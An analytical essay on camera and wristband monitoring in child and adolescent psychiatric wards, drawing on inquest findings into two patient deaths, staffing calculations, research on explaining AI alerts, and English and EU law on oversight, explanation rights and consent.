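To take a pulse and breathing rate, a staff member opens a clear picture of the patient for up to 15 seconds. Cameras like this estimate breathing from chest movement, and pulse from slight changes in the light the skin reflects with each heartbeat, so the patient has to be in view and fairly still. At 16 breaths a minute, 15 seconds covers four breaths.

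For location alerts, the software tracks which part of the room the patient is in and notifies staff of particular patterns: a long stay in the bathroom, a second person in the room, someone lingering by the door, or a patient leaving at night. Staff can then open the 15-second blurred picture. Oxford Health lets them look at most twice in a row, and if they still cannot tell whether the patient is safe, they must go to the room.

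The camera has no sound, and a picture of someone standing or walking can be badly misleading. Brian O'Donnell, who managed a children's ward in Essex when it began to use the camera, told the Lampard Inquiry (2026) that he looked at the tablet on his way to check a patient and saw them standing up and walking around. He went to speak to them anyway, as he always did, and found them in serious danger from self-harm.

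Hospitals also disagree about what the camera is for. O'Donnell said the trust's directors had presented it as an addition to observations. Oxford Health tells patients that staff can either come to the bedroom or check on them through the camera. If a camera view counts as one of the required checks, it replaces a visit, even if the hospital describes the camera as an addition.

There is a good reason to allow camera checks at night. Someone coming in with a torch four times an hour may wake the child each time, and O'Donnell pointed out that a man with a torch can frighten a girl who has been through severe trauma. He would walk to the bedroom, listen for breathing at the door and use the camera to check the pulse. If he couldn't see the child properly, he went in, or fetched a female colleague to check a girl. This still put a nurse within a few feet of the child, unlike checking a screen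 in the office. O'Donnell could not say whether everyone did the same.

### Elise Sebastian

Longview Ward, at the St Aubyn Centre in Colchester, treats young people aged 13 to 17. It began a trial of Oxevision in early 2021. On 17 April that year, Elise Sebastian, an autistic 16-year-old patient, harmed herself in her bedroom on the ward. She died in hospital two days later. In May 2025, the inquest jury concluded that neglect had contributed to her death.

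Sonia Hayes, the area coroner for Essex, reported the failings to the Essex trust, which ran the ward. Hayes (2026), in *Elise Sebastian*, found that the worker assigned to observations had to carry out about 66 in an hour, or one every 55 seconds. In that time the worker had to walk to a child, check on them, perhaps exchange a few words, and record the observation. If a proper check takes two minutes, one person can do 30 in an hour. The trust's managers knew that the ward did not have enough staff for the observations its doctors required.

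Staff had to keep Elise constantly in sight whenever she was in her bedroom. The camera images show her going in alone at about 18:10, and staff found her unresponsive at about 18:29. But her observation record places her in a communal area at 18:10 and 18:20. Hayes concluded that staff had falsified the entries for the whole hour from 17:30.

Press reports of the inquest differ from the coroner's account on two points. BBC News reported that Elise was alone for 28 minutes, but the coroner's times are about 19 minutes apart. BBC News also reported that the trust's own investigation, which Hayes read to the jury, found that someone had muted the alert on the office computer. The coroner, however, recorded that the evidence was disputed on whether staff could mute the alert or turn it down. She treated as established only that a doctor had turned the volume down on another occasion, unconnected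 with Elise's death.

The ward lacked skill as well as time. Most of the staff were new temporary workers with little experience of detained children and no training in autism, and some had no training in Oxevision. O'Donnell said that a ward calls in temporary workers because it is busy, so when they arrive somebody quickly shows them the tablet and sends them out to do observations. Counsel to the inquiry put it to him that the system gives no breathing rate outside a range of 8 to 35 breaths a minute and does not alert staff to abnormal readings. He did not know this, despite having worked on wards with the camera for about four years.

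The Wi-Fi was unreliable, so the tablets staff carried did not work properly and staff were short of information. The project board running the trial told the ward to have someone watch the fixed monitor in the office until the fault was repaired, but nobody did. According to BBC News' *Neglect at unit led to teenager's death*, O'Donnell did not think this would be a good use of a worker's time. With 66 observations an hour to cover, he may have been right that no one could be spared, but then the ward had no safe way to use the system. The board had also asked for an incident report whenever the Wi-Fi failed. It knew about the fault but received no reports, and did not ask why.

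O'Donnell also lacked the authority to appoint more staff, though he could ask for them. Before Elise's death he drew up an imaginary rota in which nobody was ill, on leave or in training, and it still had gaps. A director responded with a plan for a day shift that seemed to have enough people, but he had left out their breaks. With five people on a shift and an hour's break each, five hours of work would be uncovered.

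### Morgan-Rose Hart

Morgan-Rose Hart, who was also autistic, had just turned 18 when she moved from children's services to Chelmer Ward, an adult ward in Harlow run by the same trust. During her three weeks there, staff reduced her observations from constant to hourly. INQUEST (2023), a charity that supports bereaved families, says nobody told her mother.

The jury at Morgan-Rose Hart's inquest found that staff carried out most observations through Oxevision, except for patients who needed someone with them (Hayes, 2023, *Morgan-Rose Hart*). Doughty Street Chambers, which represented her mother, reports in its own account, *Morgan-Rose Hart*, that this was against the trust's policy and that most of the ward's staff had no training in the system.

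Staff last checked her in person at 14:06 on 6 July 2022. At 15:31, somebody reset an alert about her long stay in the bathroom without going to see her. Staff also tried several times that afternoon to take her pulse and breathing rate through the camera, which could not measure them because she was in the bathroom. They found her unresponsive at 16:20, and she died six days later. The jury found that neglect had contributed to her death and that staff had falsified observation records.

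The failed readings should have worried someone. The missing pulse reading gave staff no information about whether she was well, and the tile showed that she was still in the bathroom. Under North Staffordshire's rule, staff visit a motionless patient after repeated failed readings. Chelmer Ward needed a similar rule for a patient out of view.

### What the camera contributed

In Elise's case the camera was probably not a main cause. The jury named two main factors. One was poor observation, which it put down to low staffing and false records. The other was that she could get into her room, where nobody had properly considered what level of observation she needed. Without the camera, staff would still have had more observations to do than was possible, the record would still have been false, and she could still have got into her room.

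But a working camera might have helped her more than it helps most patients. She had moved from an area where staff recorded checks every ten minutes to a room where she needed constant observation. Even punctual checks could have left her alone for almost ten minutes, while the system could have alerted staff within moments that she was in the wrong place. During the trial, she therefore went without a protection that the trust had bought for her ward. The trust's investigation found that the Wi-Fi faults had also made staff less confident in the system, so some may have ignored it even when it worked.

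The camera did more harm in Morgan-Rose's case because it let staff carry out an observation and dismiss an alert without seeing her. The software was right about the bathroom. Hourly checks after 14:06 would have been due at about 15:06 and 16:06. Even a nurse who kept to that schedule might not have seen her for 35 minutes after the reset, and only the alert should have brought someone sooner.

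False records are a separate failure that can happen with or without cameras. O'Donnell said his wards' paper observation records had gaps every day. Overwork does not excuse a false entry, but it makes a complete record suspicious. If one person can do only 30 of the 66 checks, more than half of the entries on a full sheet must be false or describe inadequate checks. A manager who knew the workload could have seen this without watching any video.

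Substitution can also be more gradual than it was on Chelmer Ward. O'Donnell saw anxious colleagues check a patient on the camera more often than the required four times an hour. He later wondered whether a patient who worried staff that much should have had someone with them all the time. Checking the camera let staff act on their worry without asking for another person.

The maker, however, says that the system has played a critical role in preventing harm, according to an account on Patient Safety Learning. O'Donnell still thinks it is a good system when staff use it properly, and says that bathroom alerts helped his staff catch some self-harm. These are sincere reports from people who know the system, but no study has yet shown that it makes wards safer overall. O'Donnell also agreed with counsel that extra staff could have dealt with the problems he described equally well.

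### Four rules for a ward

A ward should set its staffing as if the camera did not exist. If n is the number of checks an hour and m is the minutes each takes, the ward needs nm/60 people for those checks, plus one for each child who needs constant observation. For 66 two-minute checks an hour, that is 2.2 people. The camera adds work because someone has to respond to its alerts. Twenty alerts an hour at two minutes each would raise the figure to about 2.9, or 3.1 once each person has an hour's break in a twelve-hour shift. The numbers for alerts and minutes are invented, but one worker was not enough on any plausible figures.

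The trust limited each observer on its children's wards to three patients after the Care Quality Commission (CQC), England's health and social care regulator, inspected the St Aubyn Centre following Elise's death. An observer with three patients, each checked four to six times an hour, makes 12 to 18 checks an hour, or one every three to five minutes. O'Donnell told the inquiry that the trust's adult wards still did not have this limit. He also warned that managers who count only observations leave out much of the work, such as taking patients on leave or running activities.

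The camera's stated purpose is to catch what happens between checks, and it can do that only if someone is free to respond. Hospitals may still see little point in paying for a camera that saves no staff time, especially when staff are hard to recruit. If good trials later showed that camera checks were as safe as visits for some sleeping patients, a ward could reasonably replace some of their visits with camera checks. Until then, relying on the camera to save staff time means testing an unproven practice on children.

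Each alert should also have a named responder. After Morgan-Rose's death, nobody could establish who had reset the alert, partly because staff borrowed one another's security passes. EPUT (2024) told the coroner that temporary staff now sign for a numbered pass, the "mute" button has become "reset", and the bathroom alert returns every three minutes until the patient comes out. The maker has also made the tablets get louder if an alert sounds for 60 seconds.

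Repeating the alert is an improvement, but more noise for everyone could add to alarm fatigue. After the reset at 15:31, the new setting would have produced about 16 more alerts before staff found Morgan-Rose. It would also produce six alerts for a child who takes a 20-minute shower, and 60 if ten children do so in one morning. O'Donnell remembered trying to tell a parent on the phone how their child had slept, with alerts sounding from the office screen and several charging tablets at once.

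It would be better to send the alert to one person's tablet, and then to the nurse in charge if that person does not answer within a minute. The ward could require the responder to scan a tag by the bedroom door before closing the alert. Someone could still scan the tag without looking in, but they would be at the door, and the system would record who they were. The responder needs cover during breaks and must not be the person already doing the rounds.

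Wards need a plan for outages that works with the people on shift. Under TEWV's *LIO Policy* (2024), last amended in June 2026, everyone on the ward must learn of an outage immediately, and staff carry on with all their safety duties without the system. They report faults to the maker and through the trust's incident system. If nobody on a shift has training in LIO, the ward must not use it. These rules are clearer than what Longview Ward had, but the policy requires only one trained person per shift, which may leave nobody trained when that person takes a break.

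The first rule makes this one much easier to follow. If a ward already has enough staff to do its observations, it loses only the extra protection when the Wi-Fi fails. Longview's fallback needed an additional worker to watch the monitor, and the ward did not have one. The tablets should also show clearly when they have lost their connection.

Finally, managers should compare observation records with the system's logs. In Elise's case, the images contradicted the paper record, but the trust's investigation missed the false entries even though it could have used the timings. Managers can make this comparison without watching children on video. If a nurse records that a girl is in the lounge while the log shows someone in her bedroom, a manager can ask about it the same day. Where a patient's camera is off, staff will need other ways to check the records.

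Even a modest sample would reveal a widespread problem. If 5% of entries are false and the comparison always detects them, a random sample of 59 entries has a 95% chance of including at least one false entry:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

At 66 checks an hour, a ward makes 1,584 entries a day, so a sample of 59 is under 4% of them. In practice, the log won't reveal some false entries, such as a check marked "done" on a child who was in bed all along, so the sample would have to be larger. The sampled entries also need to be checked promptly, since clear video normally lasts only a day.

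Logs are a better source than incident reports, which depend on staff reporting their own failures. EPUT assured the coroner in 2024 that incident data showed staff responding properly to alerts. Two years later, Hayes wrote that staff did not always file incident reports and that missed observations remained a concern. O'Donnell had found missed observations through the logs. Once the trust moved observations onto tablets, staff could no longer fill in gaps at the end of a shift, and a nightly printout showed him every missing entry. In 2025, entries were still missing every day.

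An entry can be missing for several reasons. O'Donnell wrote 58 letters to staff over a few months. Some replied that they had done the check but had no time to record it, others that they had been dealing with another emergency, and many that the Wi-Fi had dropped out as they saved the entry. A manager who assumes laziness will miss the faults in the equipment and the rota. O'Donnell also complained that ever more audits put pressure on nurses without providing the staff to fix the problems, so auditors should first check whether the schedule was achievable.

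### How the rules compare with the CQC guide and the EU AI Act

The first of these rules has some official support in England. The CQC's *Brief guide* (2025) sets out what inspectors look for on mental health wards that use contactless patient monitoring. Hospitals should not use the technology to reduce staff numbers, and staff should be able to show that they are meeting patients' needs for in-person care. Staff should be trained and understand proper and improper uses, and each patient's individual care plan or risk assessment should cover the technology.

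The guide does not mention outages, named responders or comparing records with logs. Its wording on staffing also leaves a gap, because Longview Ward was short of staff before the camera arrived and a manager could truthfully say that the trust had not bought the camera to reduce staff numbers. Setting staffing as if the camera were absent is a stricter test, because it requires the ward to have enough people regardless of why the camera was bought.

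The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, does not govern English wards, since the United Kingdom is outside the EU. It is still a useful comparison, and hospitals in EU countries that use similar systems may have to follow it. Its main duties of oversight apply to systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under the 2024 text, a system can be high-risk in two ways that are relevant here:

- It is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. TEWV describes LIO as a Class IIa medical device under the UK rules, and a device in that class would normally need such an assessment in the EU.
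- It has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recognising emotions from biometric data. A wristband that claims to detect a child's anger from pulse and sweating could come under this heading. Software that estimates pain probably would not, because the Act's preamble treats pain as a physical state.

A product may be hard to classify. If a company sold location alerts separately from the pulse and breathing function, the alerts might not count as a medical device, even though the alert that staff reset on Chelmer Ward was a location alert.

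Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. Article 26 puts duties on the organisations that use such systems. A hospital would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the system works, and keep the logs it controls, in most cases for at least six months. If it had reason to think the system posed a serious risk, it would have to suspend use and inform the maker.

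| Rule for the ward | CQC guide | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Staff as if the system were absent | Not to be used with the aim of cutting staff | Overseers need "support", but no staffing level |
| Named responder | Training, but no named person | Oversight assigned to competent people with authority |
| Fallback for outages | Not mentioned | Ability to stop the system, but no rule on replacement staff |
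| Records compared with logs | Not mentioned | Logs kept, but no duty to compare them with care records |

The Act covers skill, information and authority fairly directly, but Article 26 does not mention time. A hospital might argue that a trained worker with the power to override the camera met the requirement, even with 66 observations to do in an hour. A regulator could reply that a worker with that workload lacks the necessary support. This seems the better reading, although the text does not settle it.

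These duties are also not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since July 2026 have delayed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital in the EU that installs a bedroom camera now could therefore use it for nearly two years before Articles 14 and 26 apply.

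In England, the CQC inspects care and staffing, while the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates the medical devices. A button that lets anyone dismiss an alert from the office is part of the product, but its danger depends on how many people are on the ward and whether one of them will go to the room. A hospital that buys the camera has to examine the product and the ward's care and staffing together, before it switches the camera on and again whenever staffing or the software changes.

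## Explaining the system and its alerts to caregivers and children

Brian O'Donnell, the ward manager who gave evidence to the Lampard Inquiry, did not know the limits of the bedroom camera's breathing readings. He could have learned them from one sentence in his training, but not from an explanation of a single alert, because the limits apply in every room on every night.

Staff and families may need separate explanations of the system (what it measures, what it is for and how often it is wrong), the alert (why the software produced it at that moment) and the caregiver's response. The maker and the hospital can explain the system in writing beforehand and check that explanation against test results. The software usually has to generate the explanation of an alert. Only the caregiver can explain her response, which may have had nothing to do with what triggered the alert. If a mother asks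 why staff held her son, "his heart rate was high" explains the alert but not why they held him.

Some alerts hardly need explaining. The camera's bathroom alert goes off because a patient has been in the bathroom for a long time. A fuller explanation would not have helped Morgan-Rose Hart, who needed someone to go to her. Alerts are harder to explain when the software combines several measurements into one score, as a wristband for outbursts does.

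### What a nurse, a parent and a child each need

Suppose the wristband from the earlier examples sends an alert at ten past four. About one such alert in six (17%) is right. A nurse goes to look and finds the boy wearing it racing a friend along the corridor. The table gives a possible explanation for each person who might want one. The last two explanations assume that the boy is six and fifteen, respectively.

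| Who it is for | Sample explanation |
|---|---|
| Nurse, on the tablet | "Possible outburst within 3 minutes. About 1 alert in 6 is right. Heart rate and movement above his usual level. Sensor contact good. Exercise can cause this, so look at him before acting." |
| Parent, that evening | "Your son's wristband sent us an alert this afternoon. It is meant to warn us of an outburst, but it is wrong about five times in six, so the nurse went to look before doing anything. He was racing a friend, and she let them finish. That was her decision, and she can overrule the wristband whenever she thinks it is wrong." |
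| The boy, aged six | "Your band counts how fast your heart goes. It was going fast, so I came to see if you were all right. The band can't tell me why. You're not in trouble. Were you having fun, or was something wrong?" |
| The boy, aged fifteen | "The band sends us an alert when your pulse and movement fit a pattern that sometimes comes before an outburst. It's wrong about five times in six, and it can't tell what you feel, so I came to ask you. You can see what it recorded. If you think the alert was wrong, I'll write that next to it in your notes." |

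The nurse's version is short because she may have to read it while walking. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed six nursing staff during their shifts in Germany. The staff worked in home care for elderly people, so the study offers evidence about nursing work but not about children. At busy times they wanted only the main point, though they would accept more detail on a quiet evening. They preferred wording that sounded like advice from a colleague, and several described language barriers among staff. None asked how the algorithm worked. Six people recruited through one care organisation cannot show what most nurses want, but nurses on a busy psychiatric ward probably have just as little time to read.

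Some of these staff also understandably wanted explanations that would help them justify a decision in an audit. But a nurse who has restrained a boy could be tempted to copy an explanation such as "heart rate high" into his notes as though it were her reason. A ward should ask her to record separately what she saw and why she acted.

Parents usually need to know less about the model than about how staff use it. Sezgin and Boch (2026), in *The pediatric AI readiness framework*, advise against explaining the model's logic in technical terms because this may confuse families. They recommend telling families whether an AI tool contributed to a recommendation, what it is and isn't for, how uncertain it is, how the hospital protects their data, and how clinicians stay accountable and can override it. The sample for parents covers all of these except data protection, which staff should explain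 before the boy first wears the band. For families who find written information difficult, *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* suggests simplified or spoken explanations and says they should be in local languages.

A six-year-old may mainly want to know what will happen next and whether he is in trouble. Meske and colleagues say that a simplified explanation can leave out detail, but that giving reasons the system's evidence does not support is misrepresentation. By this rule, an adult could tell the boy "Your band counts how fast your heart goes" but not "Your band knows when you're cross", which could also teach him that adults will believe the band over him. For a child who speaks little, staff could use a picture of a heart and let him point to how he feels.

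A fifteen-year-old can understand nearly everything his parents can, and will probably care more about who sees the recordings. Sezgin and Boch point out that adolescents have a growing claim to confidentiality, so staff should tell him what they pass on to his parents. All four samples are drafts, and staff can test the wording by asking a child to explain the band back to them. The explanation has failed if the child says that the band tells the nurse when he is naughty.

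### How software explains an alert

Feature attribution divides a score among the measurements that went into it. In an illustrative case, the model starts from a 5% risk of an outburst, which is its average for this boy, and adds or subtracts points:

5% + 8 (heart rate) + 6 (movement) − 2 (time of day) = 17%

The points depend on the starting figure, so the same alert would come with different points if the display started from the average for all children on the ward.

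SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a common attribution method that comes from game theory. *Explainable AI* (Verhoeven, Bouisaghouane and Hulscher, 2025), a review for children's surgeons, lists it among the main techniques. SHAP adds the measurements one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. Suppose the boy's heart rate alone would raise the risk by 5 points, his movement alone by 3, and the two together by 14, while the time of day always lowers it by 2. Heart rate contributes 5 points if it comes before movement and 11 (14 − 3) if it comes after, so its average is 8. The same calculation for movement gives (3 + 9) / 2 = 6.

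The points given to each measurement are a fair way to divide the score, but they do not show what would happen if one measurement changed. A nurse who reads "+8 for heart rate" might think the risk would have been 9% if the child's heart rate had been normal, but the model would have given 6% (5 + 3 − 2), because most of the effect came from high heart rate and movement occurring together.

The points also don't show why the boy is upset, if he is upset at all. His mother may have just cancelled a visit, which the wristband can't measure. The points don't show what would help him either. A medicine that slows the heart would lower the score without calming him, and ordering him to sit still would remove the points for movement but might set off the outburst. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake such associations for causes. Verhoeven and colleagues add that people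 often assume an explanation matches the reason they expected. A nurse who already thinks the boy is aggressive could read "movement +6" as confirmation.

Other attribution methods have similar limits. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around one case, but its results can be unstable. For images, software can produce a heat map of the areas that most influenced the output. On a ward camera, the heat map might highlight the figure by the bathroom door, which the nurse can already see. Heat maps can also highlight the wrong place. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a comparison on X-rays in which heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease.

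A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different output, such as "there would have been no alert if his heart rate had stayed below 105". It is easy to understand and can show how close the case was to the threshold. Mamun and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for a system that predicts abnormal blood sugar, where they can suggest a change that might prevent the problem. Counterfactuals are less useful for the wristband, because a boy can't simply choose to lower his heart rate. One alert may also have several counterfactuals, and the display has to show just one of them. "No alert if he had moved less" would direct a nurse's attention to his movement instead of his heart rate.

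Software can also show similar past cases. For example, the tablet might show that two of the 12 earlier periods most like the current one came before an outburst. Staff who remember those periods can judge whether today resembles them. But the software matches cases on what the wristband measures, so a football match and a panic attack might look alike. Twelve cases are also too few for a precise estimate. Two out of 12 is 17%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 48%. If the earlier cases involve other children, the display must not reveal who they were.

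### The dispute over whether families need the software's reasons

Parents have a strong claim to reasons they can assess. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that families can't fully understand and consent to a recommendation from an opaque system. They fear "AI-paternalism", in which a clinician relies too heavily on the software and gives the family little say. *Reimagining paediatric care* reports that clinicians, young people and families are also asking for models they can interpret.

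*Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* argues that clinicians must understand why software flagged a baby in order to act on the warning. None of the 46 studies it reviewed reported a system in active clinical use at scale, which the review attributes mainly to the lack of explanations. That cause is hard to establish, since hospitals might also have held back because they lacked trials showing that the software helped babies.

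Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reply that existing methods are unlikely to deliver these benefits for decisions about individual patients. They prefer rigorous testing, both where a model was developed and elsewhere, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

The main worry about AI explanations is that they can be convincing without accurately describing how the model works. *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence in pediatric medicine* notes that explanations produced after the fact may not reflect how the model reached its output, and *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* adds that they can be unstable and poorly validated. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, call the result "ersatz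 understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better. Simple explanations also raise a logical problem, because if one matched the complicated model in every case, the hospital could use it instead of the model.

Much of the disagreement is about whether explanations help people find errors. Sometimes they should, because testing can show that five in six alerts are wrong but not whether a particular alert is. A father who learns that an alert depended on heart rate might point out that his son had just used an asthma inhaler, which can raise the pulse. But explanations won't expose other errors. If annotators labelled happy hand flapping as distress, the explanation "movement +6" will look sensible to everyone on the ward, and only a test against better labels would reveal the mistake.

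Testing should therefore come first, since a good explanation can't fix a system that doesn't work. But despite Ghassemi and colleagues' objection, a hospital should explain what the system is for, how often it fails and why a nurse acted as she did, all of which it can do without SHAP or a heat map.

For some wristbands, the hospital may be able to avoid the dispute by choosing a simpler model. In the study of 70 autistic young people described earlier, the best method was logistic regression, whose weights show how it calculates its result without a later reconstruction. The readable model was not less accurate in that study, although people often assume it must be. A nurse still could not learn from the weights why the boy was upset.

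### What experiments on explanations have found

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of whether explanations protect people from bad advice. The researchers randomly assigned 457 American clinicians to see AI predictions with or without image explanations. The clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure, which included chest X-rays. Each clinician saw three predictions from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

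| AI model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, accuracy was about two percentage points higher with the explanations, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is possible, but even with explanations the clinicians were much less accurate than they had been on their own.

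Newer experiments also suggest that explanations make people more willing to follow advice without making them much better at rejecting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised how often participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, but this difference was not significant. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad.

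Supporting references may have a larger effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that doctors whose first answer was wrong adopted correct AI advice 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. Doctors whose first answer was right resisted incorrect AI advice 92% of the time without a supporting citation, but only 35% of the time with one. The doctors judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, so some may have rated it as supportive because they already found the answer convincing. If the effect is real, supporting references would be harmful on a ward where most alerts are false, because staff would have many more chances to be misled than to be corrected.

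Parents may be more likely than clinicians to trust a system's wrong advice when it comes with an explanation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues, in which lay people given explanations showed more automation bias, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. Parents using a wristband at home are usually lay people too, although they know their own child far better than the participants knew the cases they were judging.

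People's own ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation works. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss and Schmitt (2026) had 128 people rate technical charts with and without written explanations from a language model. The explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26, both on five-point scales. People with the least previous exposure to such charts gained most. These ratings don't show whether the participants understood more or had good reason to trust more.

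*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, includes a study in which 118 non-experts rated counterfactual explanations above two other methods for understanding, trust and satisfaction. In another study in the review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, but the further rise to 88.5% with heat maps was not significant.

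Limited evidence suggests that explanations can prompt useful doubt. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* tested software that identifies genetic syndromes from faces. After wrong predictions, users' confidence fell by 0.154 with explanations and by 0.056 without them, but the standard errors were large. Meske and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that numerical explanations, such as a measure of certainty, can help people identify errors. Verbal explanations made people rely more on the AI, and combining words with numbers increased blind trust.

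The nurse's sample explanation in the table combines words and numbers, so a ward should test it before using it. The ward could show staff recorded alerts, including some known to be wrong, and give only half the staff the explanation. If those who saw the explanation followed more of the right alerts but also more of the wrong ones, the ward should shorten or drop it. Hospitals can't yet rely on published research instead of testing. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies with users and concluded that the methods' practical value still needs to be proven in real settings.

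### Legal rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator had refused a contract to a customer in Austria because of an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

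MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that an organisation must describe the "procedure and principles" behind a credit score so that people can understand which of their data it used. If the organisation believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The ruling requires an explanation but not disclosure of the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A hospital that sent a family only a list of model weights would probably not meet this standard.

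But the right may not apply to most alerts. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A nurse who walks over to a boy after an alert has made her own decision, and doing so hardly affects him. Restraining him would affect him significantly, but a person would still have made that decision.

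In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court read the article broadly and held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. A family could argue that staff who restrain a child whenever his score passes a threshold also draw strongly on that score. Whether a court would extend the ruling from credit to a hospital ward is uncertain. The family's claim to an explanation under this rule also weakens as nurses rely more on their own judgement.

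Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation of decisions that people make using a system's output. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, an affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, must provide the explanation. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

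The right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and this limit remains in the July 2026 text shown in the European Commission's *Article 86*. It therefore doesn't cover AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, which is probably the case for a bedroom camera that measures pulse and breathing. A wristband marketed as recognising anger could fall under Annex III, but the high-risk rules for Annex III uses do not apply until December 2027.

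Under Article 86 of the Act, the hospital must explain a decision and the AI's part in it, which a nurse could often do without a technical explanation of the model. Article 13 separately requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, but it gives families no right to an explanation. Some medical papers describe the Act as broader than this. Verhoeven and colleagues write that it effectively makes explainable AI compulsory in clinical practice, and *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* claims that any AI system in clinical use will have to explain its reasoning to users, but Article 86 requires neither.

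On the same ward in an EU country, a boy with an emotion-recognising wristband could therefore have a right under Article 86 of the AI Act that a girl with a camera in her bedroom does not have. Neither child would have it in England, where the Act does not apply. A hospital can still promise every family an account of what the system reported, what staff did and why, and include that promise in its written policy before switching the system on.

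## Asking permission and letting families challenge the system

A girl has a say in whether her bedroom camera is on only if staff ask her and are willing to accept a refusal. Explaining the camera to her is not enough. Her family also needs a way to dispute what the system reports about her. English law settles many questions about who can give permission, but hospitals have applied it to cameras in very different ways.

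### Who can consent in England

A child under 16 can consent to treatment if she understands enough to make the decision. Lawyers call this Gillick competence, after a 1985 House of Lords case. Staff apply the test to each decision separately, so a 13-year-old might be competent to decide about a wristband but not about a powerful drug. If she isn't competent, someone with parental responsibility can consent for her.

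The law presumes that 16- and 17-year-olds can make their own decisions, and those who are able to can consent to treatment as adults do. Their right to refuse is weaker, because the Court of Appeal held in the early 1990s that a parent or a court could authorise treatment that a competent young person had refused. The code of practice for the Mental Health Act now advises hospitals against relying on a parent's consent in that situation.

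Clinicians can give a detained patient of any age most treatments for mental disorder without consent. It is arguable whether filming a bedroom counts as treatment. Using the camera to take a pulse looks like nursing care, but an alert about someone lingering by the door looks more like security. Detained patients also keep their right to respect for private life, so the hospital must be able to show that any interference with it is lawful and proportionate.

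NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* explicitly covers children's wards. It says staff should always seek consent from a patient with the capacity to give it, and should take the same approach with under-16s after carefully considering their competence. If the patient can't consent, staff should ask someone with parental responsibility or someone else with legal authority. If there is no such person, they should follow a formal best-interests process with the family or an advocate.

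The Care Quality Commission's *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services*, the guide for inspectors discussed earlier, asks less of hospitals when a patient is detained. It expects them to consider a detained patient's views, but to deal with consent or best interests in other cases. A ward could therefore record a detained 15-year-old's objection, leave the camera on and still satisfy an inspector. NHS England's passage on consent, however, makes no exception for detention.

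Assent matters most for children who cannot legally consent. An eight-year-old might say that his seizure band itches, or that he minds wearing it at school but not at night, and his parents can then change the arrangement. Asking him makes sense only if his answer can change something. If his parents will use the band whatever he says, it is more honest to tell him so and let him choose what he can, such as which wrist to wear it on. They should still take his objection seriously, because a child who fights the band every evening is showing them how hard the monitoring is on him.

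### How hospitals ask

The Lampard Inquiry's July 2026 paper on other trusts describes several ways of handling permission for Oxevision. Some apply to seclusion rooms, where staff isolate a patient whose behaviour puts others at risk.

| Trust | Where | How staff ask | If the patient objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| North East London, first procedure | Seclusion rooms | They inform patients and families but do not need consent | The clinical team turns the camera off if it considers this safe |
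| North East London, October 2023 | Bedrooms | Off by default, with opt-in consent | The camera should normally stay off |
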